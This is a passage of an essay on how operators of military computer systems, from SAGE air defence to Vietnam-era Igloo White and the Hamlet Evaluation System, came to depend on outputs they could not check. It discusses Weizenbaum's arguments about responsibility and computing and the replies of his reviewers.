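# Knowledge dependence and loss of operator autonomy in military computer systems since Weizenbaum

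## Military computers and the people who operate them

Since the late 1950s, armed forces have put computers between their sensors and the people who decide whether to use a weapon. The computer gathers reports from radars, radios or cameras, works out what they probably represent, and displays the result to an operator, who decides whether to act on it. The operator usually cannot see what the sensors have detected, and does not have time to redo the calculation even if he knows how. Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), began warning about this kind of dependence in the 1970s, and philosophers, psychologists and accident investigators have since studied it.

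### One interception, from radar to weapon

SAGE, the Semi-Automatic Ground Environment, was the first computerised air-defence network in the United States. The Air Force wanted it because the Soviet Union had tested an atomic bomb in August 1949. According to MIT Lincoln Laboratory, which grew up around the project, a committee under the physicist George Valley calculated that a Soviet bomber could fly beneath the existing radar beams by staying low for only about a tenth of its journey. Closing this gap required many closely spaced ground radars, and the committee chose a computer to combine their reports as they arrived. The design therefore made the crews depend on the computer to watch so much sky at once.

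The first SAGE computer went into service at McGuire Air Force Base, New Jersey, on 1 July 1958. By 1963 the network had 24 direction centres, each with more than a hundred operator stations. (By then, as the Computer History Museum's *A SAGE Defense* points out, the main threat had shifted from aircraft to missiles.)

In about 1960, radars on land, ships and offshore platforms would detect an unknown aircraft heading for the New England coast and send their reports over telephone lines to the direction centre. *Sage*, a 1957 paper by three of the system's engineers, Everett, Zraket and Benington, puts the inflow at more than 10,000 bits a second. Most of the officers and airmen at the centre never handled this data. They sat at consoles and received what the engineers called "filtered displays".

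The computer converts the reports to a single map frame and joins successive radar returns into a track, with a position and a velocity. An operator sees the track on a 19-inch tube, along with coastlines, sector boundaries and predicted points of interception. He can call up radar data too, but the tube does not show which returns the program assigned to the track and which it dropped as clutter. Displays change every two and a half seconds, but the picture is not quite current, because for some functions new data can take several minutes to pass through the whole system.

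The engineers counted 75,000 instructions in the program behind the picture. MIT Lincoln Laboratory counts more than 500,000 lines for the finished network, though that figure probably includes a lot of software for testing and for writing other software. By either count, the program was far longer than an airman could have read. The organisation that wrote most of it employed about a thousand people by 1956.

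Someone must then identify the aircraft. IBM's *Introduction to AN/FSQ-7 Combat Direction Central and AN/FSQ-8 Combat Control Central* (1959), the manual for the SAGE computers, lists three main ways to do this. The aircraft may carry equipment that automatically answers a radio challenge, it may use set corridors and give prearranged check words and manoeuvres, or it may have filed a flight plan. The computer continuously compares the flight plan with the radar returns, counts each departure from the planned course and alerts the staff.

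When an aircraft answers no challenge and matches no flight plan, a person makes the identification. Everett and colleagues list this among the tactical judgements for which the system needs people. But the identification officer's main evidence is that the computer found no matching plan, and the display would look the same for a hostile bomber as for an airliner whose flight plan reached the computer late or garbled. If there is time, he can telephone another installation, which is his only way to get evidence that has not already passed through the program.

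Once he has labelled the track hostile, the weapons staff in another room take over. An officer there sees which airbases and missile sites are ready and where an interceptor could meet the target, and he commits a weapon by pressing buttons on his console. If the computer does not accept the entry, a small second tube displays the reason, so even in the 1950s the designers had built in a sort of explanation, at least for rejected commands. If he commits a fighter, the computer sends it steering instructions. No one looks at the target of a missile, but a fighter's crew may get close enough to look at theirs, and they report back afterwards so that the centre can judge whether to send more aircraft.

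Later systems carry out the same sequence from a few vehicles. *Patriot Air Defense System*, a chapter of a US Army field manual, describes a missile system whose radar searches for, detects, identifies and tracks targets. A computer in a truck-mounted control station processes the tracks, and each target is labelled unknown, friendly or hostile. The crew may engage a hostile target, and the computer sends the launch command. At the battalion's coordination centre, two people sit at two consoles with a status panel between them. In SAGE, identification was the officer's job, but the Patriot chapter lists it among the radar's functions, and its paragraphs on the engagement sequence do not mention the crew. This omission may only reflect the chapter's focus on equipment, but it makes it hard to tell from the chapter alone what people contribute between detection and launch.

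### Operators, outputs and advice

The *operator* is the person who acts on what such a system produces. He may be an airman at a SAGE console, a member of a missile crew, or an officer reviewing a list of proposed targets in an office far from the fighting. The *output* is whatever the system gives him to act on: a classification, a score, a warning or a recommendation. Outputs differ in how much judgment they leave to him. If the system shows only a track, he must make nearly all the judgments himself. If it labels the track "hostile", he has only to decide whether to believe the label and what to do about it. If it recommends firing, he has only to decide whether to accept the recommendation.

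A *decision-support system* is a computer system that informs or advises a human decision without carrying it out. SAGE fit this description until the officer committed a weapon. The computer then steered an aircraft, which goes beyond decision support. Many military systems also combine these roles, so it is usually better to classify what the computer does at each step than the whole installation.

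An *expert system* is a program that applies stored specialist knowledge, traditionally in the form of if-then rules. A hypothetical air defence rule might be "if an aircraft has left its corridor and does not answer challenges, treat it as hostile." Someone wrote such a rule for a reason, so in principle another person can find it and dispute it. Programs built by machine learning derive their patterns from large bodies of data and may not contain any explicit rule like this.

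Everything the operator learns from the system reaches him through its interface, the screens and controls in front of him. Puscas (2022), in *Human–Machine Interfaces in Autonomous Weapon Systems*, a study for the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research, treats the interface as a means of control because it allows the operator to monitor and override the system. The interface does provide this control, but it also creates a difficulty, because the operator monitors the system through a display that the system generates. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* (2012) notes that computer users in general see only a few of a computer's many computations and understand at best part of the models and assumptions behind the figures on the screen.

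Puscas lists operators trusting the system too much or too little as risks inherent in this arrangement, and expects machine learning to make both worse. *Automation bias* is the tendency to accept an automated output instead of searching for and weighing evidence oneself. The Stanford Encyclopedia uses the term more broadly, to cover too little reliance as well as too much.

### Autonomy of the machine and autonomy of the person

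The word "autonomy" is central to debate about military computers, but it has two unrelated meanings. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, in computer science it means the ability of a robot or program to carry out complex tasks in unpredictable surroundings for long periods without human involvement. In moral philosophy, it refers to whether a person acts on thoughts and motives that are really their own.

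Machine autonomy comes in degrees and varies from function to function. A drone may navigate by itself and still wait for an order to fire. *Mapping the Development of Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2017), a survey by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), therefore sorts systems by function. It finds that most of the functions it groups under intelligence need no direct human supervision, because little harm follows if they fail. It names two exceptions because they bear on the use of force: the detection of explosive devices, and threat assessment in defensive systems, which is the work the SAGE identification officer did.

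Puscas distinguishes automation, which is predictable, from autonomy, which is less so, but concedes that operators often cannot tell which they are dealing with. She gives the borderline case of a weapon system that uses machine learning to detect a target and determine its type, then presents the finding to an operator, who decides whether to engage. She writes that such a system is "not autonomous per se", although some of its functions are autonomous to a degree.

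This classification of the machine seems right, but it leaves open how much autonomy the operator has. A person has *intellectual autonomy* when he forms his beliefs on grounds that he can assess, and *moral autonomy* when he decides for himself what is right and can account for the decision to others. The operator in Puscas's example keeps the final decision. But if he cannot assess the finding that the object is a tank, he believes it without intellectual autonomy, and it is not obvious how much of the decision is then his.

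Diplomacy has focused mostly on the weapons rather than the people who operate them. States have met formally since 2017, under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, to discuss lethal autonomous weapons, and Puscas reports broad agreement among them that some human control must remain. A rule that a human must approve every strike restricts the weapon's autonomy, but whether it protects the operator's autonomy depends on what the operator can find out before approving the strike.

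### From air defence to target recommendation

SAGE set a pattern that spread well beyond air defence. In *We Defend Every Place*, the opening chapter of his history *The Closed World*, Edwards traces this pattern through nuclear early warning to the "electronic battlefield" of the Vietnam War. On that battlefield, from 1967 to 1972, the Air Force's Operation Igloo White turned signals from sensors in the Laotian jungle into bombing coordinates. By the late 1980s US cruisers carried Aegis, a defensive system that could track and target aircraft and missiles automatically.

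Air defence has since become the most widespread case. *Meaning-less Human Control*, by Bode and Watts, cites an estimate that 89 states operate air defence systems. An operator is formally in control, but a growing share of the work is automated. Bode and Watts compared 28 of these systems and concluded, as Bode (2021) summarises it, that decades of developing and using them have gradually reduced meaningful human control over particular uses of force.

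SIPRI describes the alleged American use of a machine-learning algorithm to search the telephone metadata of 55 million people in Pakistan for al-Qaeda couriers. In the 2020s armies began to use software that recommends targets, and manufacturers built similar techniques into weapons. The Center for European Policy Analysis (CEPA) reports that, according to the Turkish manufacturer STM, its Kargu drone identifies and tracks targets by computer vision but needs a human operator to engage them. The SAGE engineers described much the same division of labour between computer and operator in 1957.

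The information that military computers display has changed more than the division of labour between computer and operator. A SAGE display showed an aircraft's position, which a fighter pilot could check by flying there. If a program classifies a telephone user as a courier, no one can confirm it simply by looking, and the operator may never learn whether the classification was right.

The SAGE engineers thought that an operator could sometimes know better than the system. They kept people at the consoles partly because people recognised certain patterns faster and more meaningfully than the computers of the day. Experiments could partly settle how far that still holds, and for which outputs.

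Even an operator who knows better than the display may be unable to justify acting on that knowledge. An identification officer who has watched traffic over New England for years might be fairly sure, from the way a track behaves, that it is an airliner running late. He may well be right, but he cannot show others the basis for his judgment, whereas the failed match is visible to everyone on the display. If he holds back the fighters and a bomb falls on Boston, he will have to explain why he set aside the only evidence that anyone else could inspect. If he follows the display and the fighters shoot down an airliner, he can cite the display to defend his decision.

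## What Weizenbaum argued in Computer Power and Human Reason

*Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976), the best-known book by Joseph Weizenbaum (1923–2008), argues that people should keep certain tasks away from computers, however well computers could do them. Weizenbaum also argued, most clearly in a 1972 essay, that people stop taking responsibility for decisions once they depend on programs they do not understand. An operator who shoots down an airliner and then cites his display is relying on an excuse that troubled Weizenbaum throughout his years as a critic of computing. The two arguments are easily confused. The book's early reviewers replied mostly to the argument about tasks, although the argument about responsibility is more relevant to military operators.

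### How ELIZA led to the book

Early in his career, Weizenbaum worked at General Electric on the team that developed ERMA, an early deposit-accounting system for the Bank of America. In an interview for an MIT newspaper, he recalled how much fun it had been to make a machine handle crumpled paper cheques as if they were punch cards (ben-Aaron, 1985, *Weizenbaum examines computers and society*). He said it had never occurred to him at the time that the work might have social side effects he would regret.

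Weizenbaum moved to MIT in 1963, and his views changed over the next ten years as he took part in the civil rights movement, lived through the Vietnam War, and thought about how German academics had behaved under Hitler. He felt he could not sit by while his own university behaved in the same way.

Between 1964 and 1966 Weizenbaum wrote ELIZA, a program that could carry on a typed conversation in English. He describes how it worked in the introduction to his book, reprinted in the magazine Computers and People (1976). One part of the program analysed the typed sentence, and a separate script supplied the rules for playing a particular role. The famous script, DOCTOR, parodied a Rogerian psychotherapist, who keeps patients talking by reflecting their statements back to them. When a young woman typed that her boyfriend had made her come there, the program changed the pronouns and returned the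 sentence to her, which required no information about boyfriends.

The reactions to DOCTOR shocked Weizenbaum. Some practising psychiatrists believed the program could develop into an almost automatic form of therapy. Kenneth Colby and his colleagues imagined a single computer handling several hundred patients an hour, and described the human therapist as an information processor following decision rules. Weizenbaum's secretary, who had watched him work on the program for months, asked him to leave the room after a few exchanges with it. When he suggested recording conversations with DOCTOR, its users accused him of spying on their intimate thoughts. Other people took ELIZA as proof that computers could understand language in general, though he had tried to say in his paper that no general solution to that problem was possible.

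Weizenbaum had an explanation for all this. Most people have no idea how a computer works, so when it does something that looks intellectual they explain it by the only model they have, which is their own thinking. They then credit it with far too much, because any human being who could talk as ELIZA did could do a great many other things as well. This is a plausible early account of why people trust computers too much. His evidence was a handful of anecdotes, however, and the one about his secretary doesn't quite fit. She knew that DOCTOR was only a program, and she still wanted to be alone with it. If her reaction was typical, then teaching operators how a system works may not be enough to stop them from trusting it too much. (Confiding in a program is also a long way from acting on its output, so the comparison can only be suggestive.)

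### Responsibility for "what the machine says"

Weizenbaum (1972), in the *Science* essay *On the Impact of the Computer on Society*, began his case about responsibility with two programs he admired, Dendral for chemistry and Mathlab for mathematics. Both rested on explicit theories. Programming errors aside, anyone who disputes a Mathlab result must disagree with a particular piece of mathematics, and can argue the point with others. But governments and armed forces also relied on huge patchworks of code with no such theory, and Weizenbaum counted the target selection systems of the Vietnam War among them. By the time anyone used these programs, most of the original programmers had left and nobody understood the whole.

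People who act on the outputs of such a program are following rules that nobody can state. They cannot safely change those rules, because a substantial change to a program that nobody understands will probably stop it working. Once enough people depend on the program, they cannot give it up. Policy makers still believe that they pose and answer the questions, but they have handed this work to a technology they do not understand. Someone who objects to a decision has no theory to dispute and no person whose reasons they can examine. Weizenbaum concluded that responsibility had "altogether evaporated", and that humans were no longer responsible for "what the machine says".

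Weizenbaum compared this with his father's habit of ending an argument by saying "it is written". That was also an appeal to authority, but he could keep his intellectual autonomy by reading the text, imagining the person who wrote it, working out that person's values, and then agreeing or disagreeing. He thought that the Pentagon's systems had no authors in this sense. An officer who sees the label "hostile" on a console has no comparable text from which to work out an author's values.

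Weizenbaum's claim that responsibility evaporates could mean that nobody is responsible any more, or only that nobody feels responsible and nobody can say whom to blame. Some of his sentences fit the stronger claim, but the weaker one makes better sense of the essay as a whole. He writes that policy makers have "abdicated" their responsibility, which they could only do if they had it, and that the computer scientist, "like everyone else, is responsible for his actions and their consequences." He adds that this is sometimes hard to accept, because the authority to decide seems to rest with distant and anonymous forces. On this reading, people who say that the computer decided are still responsible, but speaking this way hides their responsibility from others and from themselves.

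This would take away the operator's excuse, perhaps too quickly. Weizenbaum mostly accuses policy makers, who could have declined to rely on the system. An airman posted to a console never had that choice. If he has no way to check the output and no time to look for one, it is hard to say what he should have done differently, and the essay gives no answer.

One operator appears in it, a bomber pilot. Weizenbaum says that the pilot works at an enormous psychological distance from his victims because he never sees the village or the burning children. The pilot knows what bombs do to a village, and the distance only makes it easier for him not to think about it. An operator who depends on a computer's classification is in a different position, because he may think carefully about his victims and still be unable to find out whether they are soldiers. Weizenbaum calls the effect of computers on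 policy makers "even more insidious" than the pilot's distance, as though the two differed only in degree. Psychological distance and dependence on a computer's classification often occur together, but bringing the pilot closer to the village would remove only the distance.

### Tasks that people should not give to computers

By 1976 other people had already argued about the limits of computers, including the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, who had written a book about what computers can't do. Weizenbaum thought that Dreyfus had let his opponents choose the question. The preface in *Computers and People* gives the main arguments of *Computer Power and Human Reason*, which are that human beings differ from machines and that computers ought not to do certain tasks, whether or not they can be made to do them. Weizenbaum was willing to suppose that computers would become very capable. *A Response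 to John McCarthy* (Weizenbaum, 1976), his answer to a hostile draft review, quotes his own statement that he could see no way to put a bound on the intelligence a computer might attain.

His case is spread over many chapters, and he never puts it in the form of premises. From the introduction and the answer to McCarthy it can be reconstructed roughly as follows:

Premise 1: Some tasks, such as psychotherapy, require an understanding of another person's troubles that comes only from living a human life.

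Weizenbaum's second premise is that a computer learns about the world differently from people, so its intelligence, however great, will always be alien to this range of human affairs.

Weizenbaum's third premise is that anyone who gives such a task to a computer treats the person on the receiving end as an object, less than a whole person.

Premise 4: It is wrong to treat people in this way.

Conclusion: It is wrong to give such tasks to computers, even if the results look good.

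Premise 2 is a claim about what computers cannot do, so the conclusion depends on their abilities somewhat more than the preface suggests. But it does not depend on how well they perform. Weizenbaum would still think it wrong to give patients a computer that reliably relieved their symptoms.

Premise 3 is the most doubtful. Weizenbaum supports it with the example of surgeons, who he accepts must regard the patient as an object while they cut. He thinks they should also remain aware of the whole person, but that many lose this awareness and come to see everyone as an object, including themselves. He feared that therapy by computer would teach patients to see themselves in the same way. Evidence could confirm or refute this prediction, but in his answer to McCarthy he presents it as a belief.

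The book's subtitle is *From Judgment to Calculation*. Calculation means applying a rule to facts and accepting the result. Judgment also weighs considerations that no rule has put on a common scale, including a person's values. Weizenbaum makes the same distinction between "deciding" and "choosing". A program can decide, because its rules lead to a result, but only someone who has values and can answer for them can choose. In air defence, a program that labels an aircraft hostile because the aircraft matches no flight plan has decided. An officer who asks himself whether to risk killing a hundred passengers to protect a city has a choice to make. If he simply accepts the label and follows the procedure for hostile aircraft, he isn't choosing in Weizenbaum's sense, even though he has formally approved the shot.

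People could therefore give up judgment without any help from a machine, and Weizenbaum thought they had started to do so long before electronic computers existed. He quotes Hannah Arendt's description of the Pentagon's policy makers, who calculated instead of judging. In his view, they had confused rationality with logic. Someone who makes this mistake sees a war as a problem for professional problem-solvers and a conflict between races as a failure of communication, and overlooks the possibility that the two sides want incompatible things.

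In the book, *instrumental reason* means reasoning that takes a goal as given and looks for an effective way to reach it. Weizenbaum did not object to it in its place. In the last chapter he attacks only its "imperialism", the habit of extending it to questions about which goals are worth having. In the 1972 essay's examples of this habit, a technologist asks what electronics would make large data banks safe, while a simple man asks whether we need them. The technologist also asks whether something will work, while the simple man asks whether it is good.

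A University of St Andrews lecture on the book, also titled *Computer Power and Human Reason*, summarises one of its stories. Some scientists wanted to stop the carpet bombing in Vietnam. They thought moral opposition was not enough, so they suggested the widespread use of landmines as an alternative. They probably expected the government to take a practical proposal more seriously than an objection. But such a proposal leaves the purpose of the bombing unquestioned and only offers another way to achieve it.

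Some of the book's language is much stronger than these arguments require. Weizenbaum calls science a "slow-acting poison", for instance, and many readers thought he was attacking science itself. In his reply to McCarthy, he says the book's main point, to the extent it had one, was that no single way of seeing the world is sufficient, whether it comes from computing, science, religion or politics.

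### Weapons and the people who build them

Little of this so far applies only to the military. Weizenbaum's main example in the argument about tasks is psychotherapy, and in the 1972 essay he finds responsibility disappearing from diplomacy, politics and commerce as well as from war. When he writes specifically about the military, he mostly addresses the people who build its systems and says much less about those who operate them.

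Weizenbaum had already warned in his 1972 essay that a programming error in a command and control system could launch nuclear missiles. A similar error had destroyed 117 high-altitude weather balloons at once in September 1971. He therefore argued that computer scientists had a heavy duty to make the limits of their systems "brilliantly clear". This duty matters directly to operators, because an operator who cannot inspect a program may still know when to doubt its output if someone has told him under what conditions it fails.

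In 1983 Weizenbaum reviewed *The Fifth Generation*, by the Stanford computer scientist Edward Feigenbaum and the science writer Pamela McCorduck, for The New York Review of Books. Feigenbaum and McCorduck wanted the United States to match a Japanese programme to build computers that could reason and understand speech. They quoted a Pentagon official who would pay for an American version if someone could think of a good defence application, and insisted that there were other compelling reasons to build one. Weizenbaum found none in the forty pages that followed. Feigenbaum and McCorduck also admired Israel's destruction of 79 Syrian aircraft without losing any of its own. They credited this largely to human management of the electronic battle, and said that computers would do the job in future. Weizenbaum thought that students entering AI laboratories should hear about such uses in plain words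 before they decided what to do with their talents.

In the same review, Weizenbaum complains that the authors attribute objections to unnamed "others". He cites Henry Kissinger's description of the Watergate scandal as a tragedy that had "befallen" many people, which left out the people who brought it about. The complaint is fairly minor, but it fits his argument about responsibility. "The computer decided" leaves out, in much the same way, the people who wrote the program, bought it or acted on its output.

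The New York Review of Books also printed an open letter in reply, in which Feigenbaum and McCorduck called Weizenbaum "the Torquemada of computing". He had described Feigenbaum as the principal author of their book, and they wrote that they shared the credit and the blame for it equally.

In later statements, Weizenbaum repeatedly rejected two excuses for military research. The first was that someone else would do it anyway. He told ben-Aaron that this would license any crime. The second was that a computer is a mere tool, and its makers cannot know whether others will use it for good or ill. He granted that a helicopter can rescue climbers or carry guns, and that in an ideal society nobody could predict which. But he thought anyone could predict how computers would be used in the United States, because the armed forces had paid for most computer research and adopted nearly everything useful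 that came out of it. He also disliked the word "defence" and preferred "the military", though he thought even this was too mild for machines whose purpose was to kill people.

A 1987 article on nuclear weapons, published under Weizenbaum's name in Computers and People, makes the same case through an example. A doctoral student plans a program that will let a small child give spoken instructions to a cartoon kitten and bear. Weizenbaum then imagines the same research used in a fighter aircraft. A "pilot's associate" reports an enemy tank column below and asks for orders, and the pilot tells it to destroy anything of the kind without bothering him and to keep a record. The pilot's associate was a real project. It was one of three weapon systems in the Strategic Computing Initiative, on which the American military planned to spend more than 600 million dollars over four or five years.

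Weizenbaum uses the example to show how far the student's idea of his work is from its probable use. He does not discuss the pilot's position. By giving a standing order, the pilot accepts the system's classification of this column and every later one without looking at any of them. Unlike the airman who has no choice but to depend on his console, the pilot has the authority to decide each case and gives it up in advance. It seems fair to hold him responsible for the order even if he never learns what the rockets hit.

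Weizenbaum's prediction about military use has held up fairly well. He wrote that armed forces would certainly use computer vision to steer missiles, and the Kargu drone now identifies its targets by computer vision, according to its manufacturer. But it doesn't follow that a researcher is responsible for every military use he could have foreseen. According to *Computers and People*, Weizenbaum also said that the military is not evil in itself, and that a state needs one as a city needs a fire department. So he cannot mean that all work with a military use is wrong. He asks researchers to find out the end use of their work, and then decide whether they would be willing to do that thing with their own hands.

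### Predecessors and allies

Weizenbaum did not claim to be a lone dissenter among enthusiasts, although he has that reputation. The introduction in *Computers and People* names Arendt, Jacques Ellul, Theodore Roszak and Lewis Mumford among the writers who had already expressed grave concern about the unchecked advance of science and technology. He remarks that they had only recently begun to discuss the computer. Mumford, a historian and critic of technology, was particularly important to him. They corresponded, and the 1972 essay borrows Mumford's phrase "the Myth of the Machine" to explain how people come to let technology shape their questions. Weizenbaum could add a professional's knowledge of how large programs come into being and why their users cannot read them.

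He also took a good deal from Norbert Wiener, the founder of cybernetics, whom the essay quotes at length. Wiener had warned in 1960 that people might not understand how a machine performs its task until long after it had finished, when their criticism would be too late to matter. This arguably describes the difficulty facing an operator with a few minutes to act better than Weizenbaum's own account does, because that operator has no time to consult the program's author or theory, even if the author is known and the theory is clear.

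In 1956, the German philosopher Günther Anders wrote of "oracle machines". The name closely fits Weizenbaum's later complaint, because people consult an oracle for its answer but cannot ask it for its reasons.

### What the reviewers answered

The book annoyed many of Weizenbaum's colleagues, partly because he attacked several of them by name. Kuipers (1976), writing from MIT's AI laboratory, argued in *Some thoughts on Joe Weizenbaum's book* that "harsh and sometimes shrill accusations" had obscured the book's important concerns. Sarasin (2022), who reread the book more than forty years after the first German edition, was similarly critical, struck by how backward-looking, sweeping and contradictory it was.

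John McCarthy of Stanford, one of the founders of artificial intelligence, wrote the most hostile review. According to Weizenbaum's *Response*, McCarthy's draft attributed five main points to the book: that computers cannot reason as powerfully as people, that there are tasks they should not do, that science has given people a wrong view of life, that science is not the main source of knowledge, and that certain people and institutions are bad. Weizenbaum accepted only the point about tasks as a fair statement of his position. None of the five points concerns the responsibility of people who act on computer outputs.

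McCarthy's objection about tasks was a good one. He argued that if a task is wrong in itself, nobody should do it, with or without a computer. If it is worth doing, as both men thought psychotherapy sometimes was, and a computer could cure people, he saw no reason not to use one. Weizenbaum replied that lobotomy also "cures" certain disorders, and asked what harm it does to the patient and the surgeon. His example shows that a cure can do too much harm to be justified, but not that a cure by computer would, and the two men had different expectations about that.

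McCarthy and Weizenbaum also quarrelled over a sentence in the book saying that people who know who they are do not need to ask what they should do. McCarthy found this menacing because he thought it would take a priesthood to apply it. Weizenbaum answered that he meant the opposite, that nobody needs an expert's guidance on moral questions. He may be right about that, but an operator usually depends on his system for facts. He can know that it's wrong to shoot down an airliner and still have to rely on a computer to tell an airliner from a bomber.

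The dispute soon became personal. Weizenbaum protested that McCarthy had tried to discredit the book by associating it with the New Left. In *Reply to Weizenbaum's Reply and Challenge to a Debate* (1976), McCarthy defended the draft, which he was still revising, and proposed a public debate. In *Reply to Weizenbaum* (1986), he wrote that he had already commented on these views "at more than sufficient length".

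The Nobel Prize-winning geneticist Joshua Lederberg briefly discusses responsibility in Lederberg (1976), *Weizenbaum book*, the text of a review he had sent to the *New York Times*. He agrees with Weizenbaum that compassion and judgment need a lifetime's experience of being human. He says those who deify machines deserve whatever sacrifices follow from neglecting "the human responsibility for moral decisions." So for Lederberg, people cannot hand this responsibility over to machines, even if they neglect it.

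He also proposes experience as a basis for trusting a program. He thinks we may be able to solve problems with programs that we don't fully understand, but that we should treat every such program as an experiment, "to be validated only by experience." People come to rely on many things they cannot explain in this way, and it would give an operator a respectable reason to accept an output. But it requires many trials and a reliable way of learning how each one turned out. An early-warning system for nuclear attack cannot be tested against many real attacks, and an operator who attacks a target he never sees may not learn the result.

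The fullest reply on responsibility came from Bruce Buchanan, a Stanford computer scientist who had worked on Dendral, one of the two programs Weizenbaum praised in 1972. Buchanan (1976), in *Review of Joseph Weizenbaum's Computer Power and Human Reason*, reports the claim in its weaker form, that managers and physicians do not *feel* responsible for what their programs decide. He grants that some of them have abdicated responsibility, but blames poor management. In his view, a competent manager understands the basis of a program's decisions and remains able and willing to override it. He says designers can help by writing programs that display their reasoning and answer questions about their assumptions. Buchanan asks how a program could give its user enough information "that he can accept responsibility for its output".

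This is a better question than any that Weizenbaum put to designers, and it turns his complaint about missing authors into a practical problem. It also implies that a user who lacks the information he needs to accept responsibility is in difficulty, however competent he is. Buchanan admits that programs are hard to understand and calls this "a great shortcoming". The user he has in mind is a manager or a doctor who can study the tool before relying on it and question it afterwards. The operator of an air-defence console has much less opportunity to do either.

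Buchanan also objects to Weizenbaum's trust in conscience. The book urges people to refuse when an inner voice tells them that an act is wrong, and at one point Weizenbaum wonders why anyone should have to explain such a refusal. Buchanan answers that we do not know what another person's conscience tells him, so knowing that he has consulted it does not necessarily make us safer. Buchanan thinks scientists owe the public reasons both for stopping a line of research and for continuing it.

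The objection is awkward for Weizenbaum because he had condemned the Pentagon's systems on the grounds that their output came with no reasons anyone could dispute. The identification officer who holds back his fighters because a track looks to him like a late airliner is making the kind of choice Weizenbaum wanted to protect, but he can't give such reasons either.

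## The Vietnam War computers Weizenbaum used as evidence

Weizenbaum objected that the Pentagon's programs gave no reasons that anyone could dispute, but he wrote very little about the programs themselves. His 1972 essay mentions "target selection systems used in Vietnam" in half a sentence, next to the Pentagon's war games, without naming the systems or explaining how officers used them. The book extends the objection to battlefield planning. According to a University of St Andrews lecture on the book, *What computers shouldn’t do*, Weizenbaum grouped battlefield planning with psychotherapy and law cases as work that computers should not handle. One of his main reasons was that large programs are "incomprehensible", meaning that nobody understands them as a whole.

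Much of the evidence about the war's computers was secret when Weizenbaum wrote. Enough has since been released to test his claims, and some hold up better than others, partly because the phrase "what the machine says" covers three different situations. An official may depend on a computer's judgment, for example that sensor signals indicate a passing truck. He may depend on figures that people produced and a computer only combined and printed. Or he may depend on records that people falsified, which a computer stores and prints just as it would true ones.

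### Igloo White and the machine's judgment

Operation Igloo White comes closest to what Weizenbaum described. The Air Force scattered thousands of sensors, disguised as twigs, jungle plants and animal droppings, along the Ho Chi Minh Trail, the communist supply route through Laos. The sensors detected engine noise, body heat, movement and the scent of urine. Their signals went to the Infiltration Surveillance Center in Thailand, where IBM 360/65 computers displayed them as a white "worm" moving across a map grid.

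Once the computers had worked out the worm's direction and speed, the centre radioed coordinates to F-4 jets, whose onboard computers flew them to the right grid square. The central computers could also release the bombs. Edwards writes in *We Defend Every Place* that the process normally took no more than five minutes, and that in most cases no American ever saw the target. Weizenbaum's bomber pilot was far from his victims but knew roughly what he was bombing, while the F-4 pilot might not know whether there was anything below him except trees.

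Some crews had some evidence of their own besides the computer's estimates. A wartime history of the campaign in Laos from CHECO, an Air Force project that recorded the service's own operations, describes strikes on set points along the strings of sensors. Crews timed these strikes by the computer's estimates of when trucks would pass, but some flew Navy and Marine A-6s with radar that could detect moving vehicles. If no trucks turned up while an aircraft was circling, the crew bombed one of several other targets that Task Force Alpha, the unit running the centre, had picked for the day.

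The technicians at the displays probably did not understand the programs, but their main difficulty was that the sensors could be fooled. Edwards writes that the guerrillas learned to fool them with tape-recorded truck noises and bags of urine, then used the trail at their leisure after the Americans had bombed an empty part of it. He does not say how often this happened. A technician who had read every line of the code would still have seen the same worm on his screen. He needed someone to look at the road, or at least to tell him how easily a tape recorder could imitate a truck. The display was also little help after a strike, because the worm disappeared, presumably whether the bombs had hit a truck or a tape recorder.

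The Air Force claimed to have destroyed more than 35,000 trucks. Daytime reconnaissance flights rarely found the wrecks, and officials said the enemy had dragged them into the jungle overnight. In 1971 a Senate subcommittee pointed out that the previous year's claim was much larger than the American embassy's estimate of all the trucks in North Vietnam. Edwards calculates that even if the official total were right, each truck would have cost about $100,000 to destroy, while the truck and its load were usually worth a few thousand dollars at most.

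The senators did not need to understand the program to challenge its results in the subcommittee's report, because they could compare them with an independent estimate. Weizenbaum therefore overstated the case for policy makers when he wrote a year later that there was no basis on which anyone could challenge "what the machine says". He was closer to the truth about the technicians, because an embassy's estimate of all the trucks in a country can expose an impossible annual total but cannot help someone who has five minutes to decide about one worm.

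### The hamlet scores

The Hamlet Evaluation System, which rated the security of hamlets in South Vietnam, was one of many statistical systems from Robert McNamara's time as Secretary of Defense. McNamara had used operations research as an executive at Ford. When the system began in 1967, American district advisers graded each hamlet from A to E, based on their own impressions. Two studies in 1968 found that these grades did not always match conditions on the ground, and the government hired a defence consulting firm to devise a more objective method. Dell and Querubin (2017), in *Nation Building Through Foreign Intervention*, reconstructed that method from old computer tapes and uncatalogued documents.

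From July 1969, advisers and their subordinates collected answers to 169 monthly and quarterly questions about security, politics and the economy, working with South Vietnamese officials who visited hamlets and interviewed residents. The program divided most of the questions among nineteen submodels. In each submodel it began by treating all five classes of hamlet, from A (very secure) to E (very insecure), as equally likely. It then went through the answers one at a time and revised these probabilities with Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence:

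P(class | answer) = P(answer | class) × P(class) / P(answer)

Suppose, with invented figures, that the probability of a certain answer is 0.05 for an A hamlet, 0.10 for a B, 0.20 for a C, 0.30 for a D and 0.35 for an E. Since the five classes started out equally likely and these figures add up to 1, they are also the revised probabilities of the classes. An A counted for five points, a B for four, and so on down to one for an E, so the expected score is 5 × 0.05 + 4 × 0.10 + 3 × 0.20 + 2 × 0.30 + 1 × 0.35 = 2.2. The program rounded this to 2, a D. It then combined the nineteen rounded scores two or three at a time. To combine two scores, it averaged them and rounded down, so a 5 and a 4 made a 4. Military planners received one overall grade for each hamlet, and the program never saved or printed the unrounded scores.

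The designers got the probabilities for one submodel by sending military officers a survey, which told them "you have been selected to participate in the design of a Bayesian processor". The officers' estimates varied widely, so the designers threw out the most extreme ones and averaged the rest. The grade therefore came mainly from the advisers' answers and the officers' guesses. The computer did more arithmetic than anyone could have done by hand, but it added no evidence about any hamlet.

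Planners used the grade in choosing where to bomb. More than half of the air attacks in South Vietnam were not responses to current intelligence, and corps commanders planned most strikes in advance from a fixed quota. They considered a hamlet's grade along with their goals for the region, enemy movements and the positions of friendly forces. To measure the grade's effect, Dell and Querubin compared hamlets just below and just above a rounding threshold. The two groups were very similar before grading, so a later difference in bombing was probably due to the grade.

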